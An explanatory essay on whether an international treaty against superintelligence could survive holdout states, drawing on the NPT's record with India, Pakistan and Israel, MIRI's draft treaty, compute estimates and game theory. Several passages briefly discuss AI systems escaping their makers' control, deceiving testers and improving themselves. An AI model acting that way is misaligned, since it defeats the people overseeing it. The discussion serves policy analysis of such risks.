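# Can an AI treaty tolerate holdout states, as the nuclear regime tolerated India, Pakistan and Israel?

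## Treaties, outsiders and what an AI agreement would restrict

An international treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it. Arms-control treaties have therefore had outsiders, states that decline to join and remain free to build what the members have given up. The usual example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. All three have nuclear weapons. Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, recalls in the magazine Asterisk that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 states with military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

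Some AI researchers want a similar treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns for such a ban, argued that if anyone develops superintelligence anywhere on Earth, people everywhere are under threat. If that is right, a state outside an AI treaty could do far more damage than one more nuclear-armed state has done, and the nuclear record may be a poor guide. Still, that record covers more than fifty years in which a security treaty has coexisted with nuclear-armed states outside it.

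### The nuclear bargain

The eleven-article NPT divides its members into two classes by a single date (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. In Article I, these five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state get them. In Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire them.

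The members without weapons also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Article III applies these safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In return, Article IV preserves the members' right to civilian nuclear energy, and those with the know-how promise to share it. Also in return, all parties undertake in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. This undertaking matters chiefly for the five nuclear-weapon states and has no deadline.

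Members now complain about this last promise. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without a final document. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, called this "another blow to the grand bargain at the heart of the treaty". He attributed it to the lapse of the last US–Russian arms-control treaty, the modernisation of nuclear forces and plans to deploy more weapons, and did not list the existence of armed non-members as a cause.

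The NPT took effect before every state had joined. Article IX required ratification only by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other signatories. France and China stayed out at first, as did Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which Robichaud notes had active weapons programmes. He compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. Membership grew from 46 states to 91 by the first review conference in 1975, and over the following decades governments added export controls and stricter inspections. The treaty thus began with more holdouts than it has now, and its members had time to tighten the rules. It is much less clear whether members of an AI treaty would have as much time.

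### Who is outside

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, the treaty has 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea, and four states remain outside: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. All four are non-parties, meaning states that have not consented to the treaty. A holdout is a non-party that has, or could soon have, the capability the treaty restricts. South Sudan, independent only since 2011, has no nuclear weapons programme, so it is not a holdout and has little bearing on what a treaty can tolerate.

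*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, gives the latest estimates of the arsenals. The estimates include every warhead a state has, even retired ones awaiting dismantling.

| State | Position under the NPT | First test | Estimated warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 1945 | 5,042 |
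| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 1964 | 620 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 1960 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | 1952 | 225 |
| India | Never joined | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 1998 | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | None acknowledged | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 2006 | 60 |

India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, have about 450 warheads between them, a little under 4 per cent of the world's 12,187. All these figures are uncertain, especially Israel's, because its government does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Their small share of the total does not mean the danger is small. Kristensen and Korda report that in May 2025 Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. The NPT's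 survival despite these holdouts is not evidence that South Asia is safe.

Because of the cut-off date, India, Pakistan and Israel cannot qualify as nuclear-weapon states, so each could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the definition would require amending the treaty, and under Article VIII an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989 and afterwards joined. No other state has given up bombs of its own making to join. An AI treaty with a similar cut-off that let existing leaders keep what they had but denied latecomers the same right would give them the same reason to stay out.

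### Staying out, leaving and cheating

A state can escape a treaty's limits by holding out, by joining and later withdrawing, or by staying a member and breaking the rules in secret. People discussing whether the NPT "works" often treat these as one problem, though they need different remedies.

Article X of the NPT allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are. North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, but governments have never settled whether it took effect. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts North Korea among 191 parties and describes the withdrawal as legally contested. Our World in Data's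 *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) classes it as a member because UNODA still lists its accession.

Iran may be the next state to withdraw from the NPT. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October 2026 that withdrawal was on the agenda of Iran's parliament, while the foreign ministry said that Iran would keep to its obligations as long as it remained a member. According to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, the head of the parliament's national security commission has said that legislators have already drafted the bills and are waiting for a decision by the state.

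A cheat, by contrast, remains a member of the treaty while breaking it. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme while a party to the NPT, and in the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. Robichaud traces the weakness to the basic safeguards agreement, under which each state declares the materials and facilities that inspectors will see. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it too applies only to states that accept it, and about 140 have. A state can also come very close to a weapon without breaking the treaty, because the NPT permits members to enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes.

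One state can occupy more than one of these positions, as North Korea did by cheating in secret and then openly leaving. The legal situation differs in each case. When a party cheats, the other parties can point to a promise it has broken, and inspectors usually have some right to look. When a party leaves, it may keep technology that its membership helped it acquire. A holdout has broken no promise to the treaty's members, and inspectors may enter only the sites it chooses to open to them. Better verification, which takes up much of the writing on AI treaties, helps against cheating but by itself does little about a state that never agreed to any inspection.

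### What a treaty can ask of a state outside it

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code for how states make, apply and end treaties, also covers third states, meaning those that are not parties to a given treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 adds that a treaty can place a duty on a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the duty in writing. Rights are easier to confer, because Article 36 presumes that a third state assents to a right the parties intend to give it, until there is some sign to the contrary.

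Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind non-parties as customary international law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. But custom normally needs a body of practice, and a new AI treaty would start with hardly any. Custom would also be weakest against the states that mattered most, those that had objected to the rule from the beginning and acted on their objection.

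Members can still try to change an outsider's choices, or look outside the treaty for a duty that binds it. They can offer technology, trade or protection to make joining worth more than staying out, or deny the outsider the materials it needs. The NPT does much to restrict supply within the limits of Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because the duty falls on the supplier. In Article III, each party promises not to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. This covers states that have not joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which all count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty's definition.

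The Security Council can also impose duties and sanctions on any UN member under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The legal objection about consent does not apply, because the state consented when it joined the United Nations, but a permanent member can still veto the order. As a last resort, treaty members could threaten or use force against an outsider's facilities, though whether that would be legal is a separate and much harder question. Robichaud credits the slow spread of nuclear weapons to security guarantees, export controls, sanctions, military pressure and a norm against acquiring the bomb. He thinks the norm, the only one of these that a treaty clause cannot supply, may have mattered most.

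### What an AI treaty would restrict

The fullest public proposals for an AI treaty come from MIRI. The version Scher presented in August 2025 had sixteen articles and would restrict large training runs, the chips that make them possible, and some AI research. He spoke for himself and warned that the text was still changing.

Training is the process that produces an AI model. Computers adjust the model's internal numbers, many billions of them, over a vast number of examples until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. The total arithmetic in a training run is its training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). To a first approximation:

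training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A developer running 10,000 of them for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Eight chips running at the same rate would need more than 340 years to do the same work. A treaty can therefore set a threshold in FLOP or number of chips without affecting most ordinary computer users. Scher set the threshold for monitoring at eight H100-equivalents, which he priced at $200,000 to $300,000. Training above a compute limit would be illegal, and a new international agency would monitor medium-sized runs.

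Proposals for AI agreements usually focus on controlling computing power because chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. An H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town and is difficult to hide. New chips are even easier to track. Nvidia designs many of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines needed to make them. Scher estimated that about three factories in the world make all the logic dies, the parts of the chip that do the calculating, though he called this estimate speculative. Inspectors could count what leaves those factories. Chips already sold are harder to track, especially in small data centres, and for these Scher relied on domestic reporting laws, whistleblowers and inspections on demand.

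Robichaud compares AI chips to enriched uranium and plutonium, the bottleneck for bombs, but notes that the comparison is weakened by the difficulty of telling whether a cluster of chips is doing harmful or harmless work. Scher's proposal would gather the chips in monitored facilities and permit inference and small experiments there. One way to enforce those limits is to cap the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates, while groups of chips that only run a model exchange very little, so the cap would cripple large-scale training and leave most inference intact. Scher conceded that this might fail if developers get better at training over slow connections. The cap would also not help once somebody had trained a dangerous model, because running it would then be the hazard. In August 2025 he did not think anyone had, but that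 judgement needs revisiting with each new generation of models.

Limits on chips alone would not work for long, so the proposal also restricts research. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If researchers cut it by a factor of ten, 1,000 chips could do what had taken 10,000, and a limit set in FLOP would be too high. But research is harder to detect than a large data center, which can use as much electricity as a town, and Scher listed verifying a research ban among the plan's weak points.

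The preamble to MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, opens with the same words as the NPT and cites earlier arms-control and non-proliferation agreements as precedents. The draft is still a proposal and has no legal force. By the autumn of 2026, no binding treaty on superintelligence had taken effect.

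## Whether a single holdout could defeat an AI treaty

The argument that an AI treaty could not tolerate holdouts runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would be a catastrophe for every country, wherever they had built it.
2. A holdout could build one.
3. Neither deterrence nor defence would prevent the harm.
4. Therefore a treaty that leaves even one holdout free to build cannot keep its members safe.

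MIRI accepts all three premises. The version of its proposal that followed Scher's August talk, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives rough estimates of how soon an outsider could catch up. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. In a note to its draft treaty, MIRI cites India, Pakistan and Israel and warns that a non-signatory building a single superintelligence would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

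If a holdout could build a superintelligence, it follows only that an AI treaty cannot guarantee its members' safety. The NPT has never guaranteed anyone's safety either. An AI treaty with holdouts might still be worth having if it made a catastrophe much less likely. That depends largely on how likely a holdout is to try, how fast it could succeed, and what other countries could do about it.

### Why nuclear holdouts may have been tolerable

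Any explanation of how the NPT survived India, Pakistan and Israel is partly guesswork, because there is no comparison case without these holdouts. Four features of their nuclear programmes probably helped the treaty survive.

The harm that nuclear holdouts could do has limits. A nuclear war in South Asia would be a disaster well beyond the region, but a country can fire only the warheads it has, and those warheads cannot produce more. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the strategic logic of racing to superintelligence, that nuclear weapons need humans to operate them, whereas a superintelligence could act on its own.

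The threat of retaliation also gives a nuclear-armed government a strong reason not to use its weapons, even decades after it built them. Threatening a government that had lost control of an AI would achieve nothing, because that government would not have chosen the harm and could not stop it. To deter the harm, the threat would have to come earlier and influence the decision to train the system.

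Other countries must notice a holdout's project in time to respond. Nuclear programmes are slow, which gives other countries a chance to notice them. A large data centre is also hard to hide but, as Robichaud noted, outsiders can hardly tell harmful computing from harmless. The warning could therefore come late.

Finally, the nuclear holdouts had local aims. India and Pakistan armed largely against each other, and Israel against enemies in its own region. Distant governments could regard these arsenals as mainly a threat to others. A holdout might build superintelligence for equally local reasons, but if it lost control of the system, the damage could spread far beyond its region.

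### Many small risks or one weak link

Some arithmetic shows how the danger grows with the number of holdouts. If each of n holdouts has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe over some period, the world comes through unharmed only if all of them do no harm, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of three holdouts independently has a 10 per cent chance of defeating the treaty, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. With ten holdouts, it is 65 per cent. The risk also grows with time, so if the 10 per cent applies to each decade, three holdouts produce a 79 per cent chance over fifty years. This growing risk is awkward for Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last for decades.

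The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If superintelligence is hard to control, it is hard for every builder, so the holdouts would tend to fail together. In the extreme case where either all of them would lose control or none would, three holdouts are no more dangerous than one and the total stays at 10 per cent. The value of p also depends on three steps, because a holdout must try to build superintelligence, succeed before anyone stops it, and then lose control. If the chances of these steps are 50, 40 and 50 per cent, p is 10 per cent. Halving any one of them, for example by making chips harder to buy, would halve p and reduce the total for three independent holdouts from 27 per cent to 14.

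In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the general problem of holdouts with an island where each landowner maintains the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends only on the lowest wall. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good, and contrasted it with goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to international cooperation. Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link, because the virus could spread again from the last infected country. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, so if a country with 4 per cent of the total refuses to cut, the others can still cut the remaining 96.

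Each new nuclear arsenal adds danger, but it does not cancel the benefit of all the other countries that went without. A single holdout seems able to defeat a ban on superintelligence, at least if an uncontrolled system anywhere would be a catastrophe everywhere. In a post about states outside its proposed agreement, MIRI writes that one incautious project could nullify the caution and sacrifice of every member.

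Looking only at the weakest link misses how much the risk falls as holdouts join, even though any one that remains could still cause a catastrophe. When p is small, each holdout that joins and complies removes roughly its own share of the risk, because the formula above gives nearly the same answer as adding the separate chances. For three holdouts at 10 per cent each, the sum is 30 per cent and the exact figure is 27. If ten such states would otherwise be building and seven of them join and comply, the chance of catastrophe falls from 65 per cent to 27.

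### How long a holdout would need

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, up from eight in the August version of the proposal. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they would need five years.

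A holdout is not bound by the 16-chip limit. With 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Its limit is the number of chips it already has and can still buy or make. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP is not in itself catastrophic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and because better methods will achieve more with the same amount of computing.

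The argument therefore depends most on how fast methods improve, and researchers disagree widely about that rate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year. They looked only at pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Scher and colleagues use this figure in arguing for a ban on research.

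Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then fitted this equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family are trained with similar methods and differ mainly in scale. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. However, k is the least certain part of this calculation. Used separately, the three families give annual improvements of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, with margins of error that range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

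The highest figures are Scher's own. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he estimated how quickly the least compute used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was sixteenfold a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of which scores had the best data was 57, which he rounds to 60. Overall, he expects a rate of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a newsletter essay that surveys these estimates, gives a guess of tenfold.

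If the compute required for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of r each year, a holdout that starts with a thousandth of the requirement would have enough after log(1,000) ÷ log(r) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Who gives it | Stated range | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.5× to 64× | 6.3 | 17 to 1.7 |
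| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1× to 50× | 3.9 | never to 1.8 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2× to 50× | 3.0 | 10 to 1.8 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2× to 200× (overall view) | 2.5 | 10 to 1.3 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 2× to 200× (overall view) | 1.7 | 10 to 1.3 |

The thousandfold gap is invented, but doubling it to 2,000 would delay a holdout progressing at sixfold a year by less than five months. If the holdout also doubled its stock of chips every year, its effective rate would be twelvefold, and it would close the thousandfold gap in only 2.8 years.

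The larger figures probably do not apply to an isolated holdout. Scher measured the rate of catching up with a capability that someone has already reached, which he distinguishes from pushing the frontier forward. Followers have large advantages because they know the capability is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train on the leading model's output, a technique called distillation. If a treaty halted the leaders before anyone had built a dangerous system, the holdout would have to make the final advances with nobody to follow. The sixfold estimate fits that situation better, since Ho and colleagues looked at the frontier and left out models they knew to be distilled. If the dangerous system already existed when the treaty began, perhaps locked away by a company, the catch-up rate would apply, and the holdout might also try to steal the system.

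Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the sixfold estimate, disputed Scher's method in an online exchange. He first suggested that two wasteful models had produced the steep trend, but withdrew the point after Scher removed them and the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. He still thought the numbers were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and because newer models do more of their computing after training, when they answer questions. He agreed, however, that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. His forecast for the year to September 2026 implied roughly a thirteenfold fall, compared with Scher's twentyfold.

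A holdout short of chips might also gain less from each algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements help more at larger scales, part of the measured progress came from developers building ever larger models, and a holdout stuck at a small scale would miss it. The experiments were tiny by modern standards, though, and researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to apply the results to real systems. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* estimates that the transformer's gain at large scale is between tenfold and fiftyfold, but reports that another well-known change, multi-query attention, made no difference to training.

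A research ban would slow the holdout further, because members' scientists would stop publishing discoveries it could use. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. If the ban cut the holdout's progress from sixfold to twofold a year, the wait would lengthen from 3.9 years to ten. But progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. One discovery of that size would shorten the ten years to about seven, perhaps with no warning. They also worry that somebody might find a different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

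MIRI concedes that research in non-party states could eventually cancel the members' advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years for a state with little compute. At Scher's figure of a twentyfold improvement a year, a thousandfold gap in compute would close in 2.3 years. Both can be right only if an isolated holdout improves much more slowly than followers do today, or if the gap is far wider than a thousandfold. Both conditions are plausible, but nobody has tested either.

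### Whether a holdout would want to build it

On Hirshleifer's island, a landowner who neglects his wall floods his own fields along with everyone else's, so he has good reason to keep it as high as his neighbours'. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about superintelligence. They write about the United States and China, but the reasoning extends to any holdout.

The argument starts from what advocates of a race believe: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these assumptions, a state that tries to build superintelligence risks a pre-emptive attack from its rivals. If it escapes attack, it may lose control of a system that can defeat the world's armies. If it keeps control, a handful of people inside the country will hold power that no court or parliament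 can check. A state that understood this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only out of fear that someone else was about to.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, paired in the order that fits a trust dilemma, are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the chance of the other holding back at q can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from building, so restraint is better whenever q is above one in nine. This is why they think a treaty could work with far from perfect inspections and might need no enforcement beyond the prospect of a war.

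The result is sensitive to the payoff for building alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, a state needs to be at least 50 per cent sure of the other's restraint before it will hold back. If it rises above 10, the state will build regardless of what it expects the other to do, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of a rational state that builds. In their example, the United States is on the brink of superintelligence. It puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back at 20 per cent. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds.

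Katzke and Futerman's argument is also weaker when applied to holdouts, because states do not end up outside a treaty at random. A government that takes the danger seriously has a strong reason to join, so those that stay out will tend to be the ones whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated or trust their own engineers to handle it. The argument is therefore most persuasive about the states that would probably have signed. MIRI adds that companies in non-party states would press their governments to allow AI development close to the point of danger, since the companies would collect the profits and could never pay for the damage. Still, Katzke and Futerman do show that a holdout able to build dangerous AI may not want to, and that persuading its leaders of the risk could do as much as denying them chips.

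### Whether other countries could defend themselves

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the argument's premise. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. They expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on lesser ones, and think a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. They regard deception of testers by AI systems as an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve.

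Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI could outperform humans at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events or precise model to calculate them from. That objection applies equally to p in the formula above, but it does not show that p is small. Their account of gradual, well-tested adoption describes businesses with customers and regulators, so it is less reassuring about a rushed, secretive state project, the sort of holdout that worries MIRI.

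Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative to non-proliferation is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI has already spread too widely to contain, and that limiting AI to a few controllers creates single points of failure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they give the example of programs that search software for security flaws, which have outperformed humans for years and which anyone can download. Attackers gained from these programs, but defenders gained more because they had better access to the systems they were protecting. They write that a regime that relies on non-proliferation could collapse after a single breakthrough in cheap training, and that a society that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

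The critics and MIRI both expect better methods to gradually weaken any limit on chips. MIRI concludes that a treaty must restrict research as well, while Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should prepare for the limit to fail. Which conclusion is right depends on whether anyone could survive that failure, and Scher and colleagues think nobody could. They argue that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence wins in the end, there may be a period when AI can break into critical systems that nobody has yet secured. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one weapon too dangerous and too hard to defend against, though they have no measurements to support this judgement.

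Narayanan and Kapoor concede that non-proliferation might be necessary if future AI were superintelligent, and that some of their own remedies, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. In the formula, open release would raise n, the number of actors who might cause a catastrophe. Better protection for hospitals and power grids does not have this drawback, and a government could pay for it whether or not it joined a treaty.

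Other critics expect superintelligence to be controllable. If they are right, a holdout that built one would not destroy the world by accident, and its government would remain in charge, with aims that other states could discover and fears they could exploit. This would restore some of the conditions that made nuclear holdouts tolerable, but perhaps not enough of them. On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, the holdout could use a controlled superintelligence to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, leaving no one able to threaten it credibly.

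Using more chips to stay ahead of a holdout is mostly an alternative to a ban and can do little to support one. Hirshleifer also described best-shot goods, where the strongest single contribution protects everybody, and a well-controlled superintelligence in the right hands might be one. However, a treaty like MIRI's stops its members from building it. They would have far more chips than the holdout and could run far more copies of existing models, but the holdout could eventually build a more capable model.

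If AI progress were gradual, treaty members who saw a holdout starting to overtake them could resume work themselves, since, as Katzke and Futerman note, slow improvement gives other states time to match it. They would not have that time if AI systems took over AI research and began to improve themselves quickly. Epoch AI's essay suggests that a shortage of training compute would slow such a process, which is mildly reassuring about holdouts with few chips. But it still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in efficiency within one year. At that rate, the thousandfold gap would close in about seven months.

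### Holdouts that drive members away

A holdout can wreck a treaty without coming close to superintelligence, and MIRI lists several ways this could happen. Members must pay to monitor the holdout, which is hardest on small countries and those that join early. Researchers may move there, and the relevant group is small enough that even a few departures would matter. A member might secretly send its forbidden research abroad, and even the suspicion of this would damage trust. Firms that pay to comply will complain that competitors outside the treaty do not, and will lobby their governments to stay out or leave.

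Fear of a secret project could do more damage than any of these. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a member should keep to the treaty as long as it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that nobody else is building superintelligence. With a single holdout, the member therefore needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that the holdout is not building it. With three independent holdouts, it must be at least 48 per cent confident about each, and with ten, 80 per cent. A holdout that has no dangerous project but lets nobody check could push members' confidence below that level. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders would have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

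The two dangers call for different responses. If a holdout is close to success, only measures that stop or slow its project will help, however loyal the members are. If it merely frightens or undercuts the members, they could share the cost of monitoring, shut its AI services out of their markets, or persuade it to open its data centres to inspectors without joining. MIRI thinks that a coalition controlling the supply of chips could manage both dangers and that partial membership is "not a deal-breaker". The NPT's record is encouraging only about the loss of members, since no state except North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

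## India: sanctioned in 1974, given an exception in 2008

India supported the idea of a non-proliferation treaty before it refused to join the NPT. In 1965 it and a small group of non-aligned countries proposed that the nuclear powers give up their arsenals in return for everyone else's promise not to acquire any. The NPT of 1968 required the nuclear powers only to negotiate on disarmament. The Government of India's *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, which ministers put before parliament in May 1998, objected to this "arbitrary division between nuclear haves and have nots". China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. According to the paper, India asked the major powers for security guarantees in the 1960s but did not receive the assurances it sought.

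India's private reasoning was more tactical. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study from a defence institute in New Delhi, draws on government papers from April 1968. In one, M. A. Husain, India's delegate at the disarmament talks, treated the refusal to sign as settled. He advised against proposing amendments, because that might seem to commit India to signing, and against dwelling on the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers might respond with better guarantees. India's main public objection was that the treaty left existing arsenals free to grow. Husain thought this issue did not belong in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but he wanted diplomats to keep raising it to justify the refusal. A committee of senior officials then proposed that India vote for stronger disarmament clauses while complaining that those clauses did not go far enough.

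The complaint about discrimination may still have been sincere, since the treaty's cut-off date gave China a status that India could never have. But the papers suggest that a fairer text would not have brought India in. The drafters of an AI treaty could likewise remove every unequal clause and still fail to win over a state whose rival already had the capability. The threat of losing aid did not bring India in either. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi warned parliament in 1968 that staying out might cost India foreign aid, and parliament backed her.

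### A bomb from a peaceful reactor

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs, and chemists can separate it from the spent fuel. India got its first plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai that started up in 1960. Canada supplied the reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India promised both countries to use them only for peaceful purposes. International inspectors could not check whether India kept its promise because, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes, IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor.

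India then argued that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. In November 1970 the United States told India that using the plutonium for explosives of any kind would be incompatible with their agreements. According to Firstpost, Indian officials replied that they did not intend to make nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use the technology for any peaceful purpose. In May 1974 India detonated what it called a peaceful nuclear device. A month later the US Secretary of State admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to a record in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

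The suppliers had known about the danger. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a US diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, cited a Canadian regulator's 1972 view that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. But US officials could not tell whether India had decided to test, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. A later inquiry found that each intelligence analyst had assumed someone else was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions.

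### The suppliers organise

A year after the test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might develop nuclear weapons, Robichaud writes in Asterisk. Kissinger responded through a small, discreet meeting of countries that sold nuclear technology. Seven of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada) met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a list of exports that would require IAEA safeguards, and on restraint in selling equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

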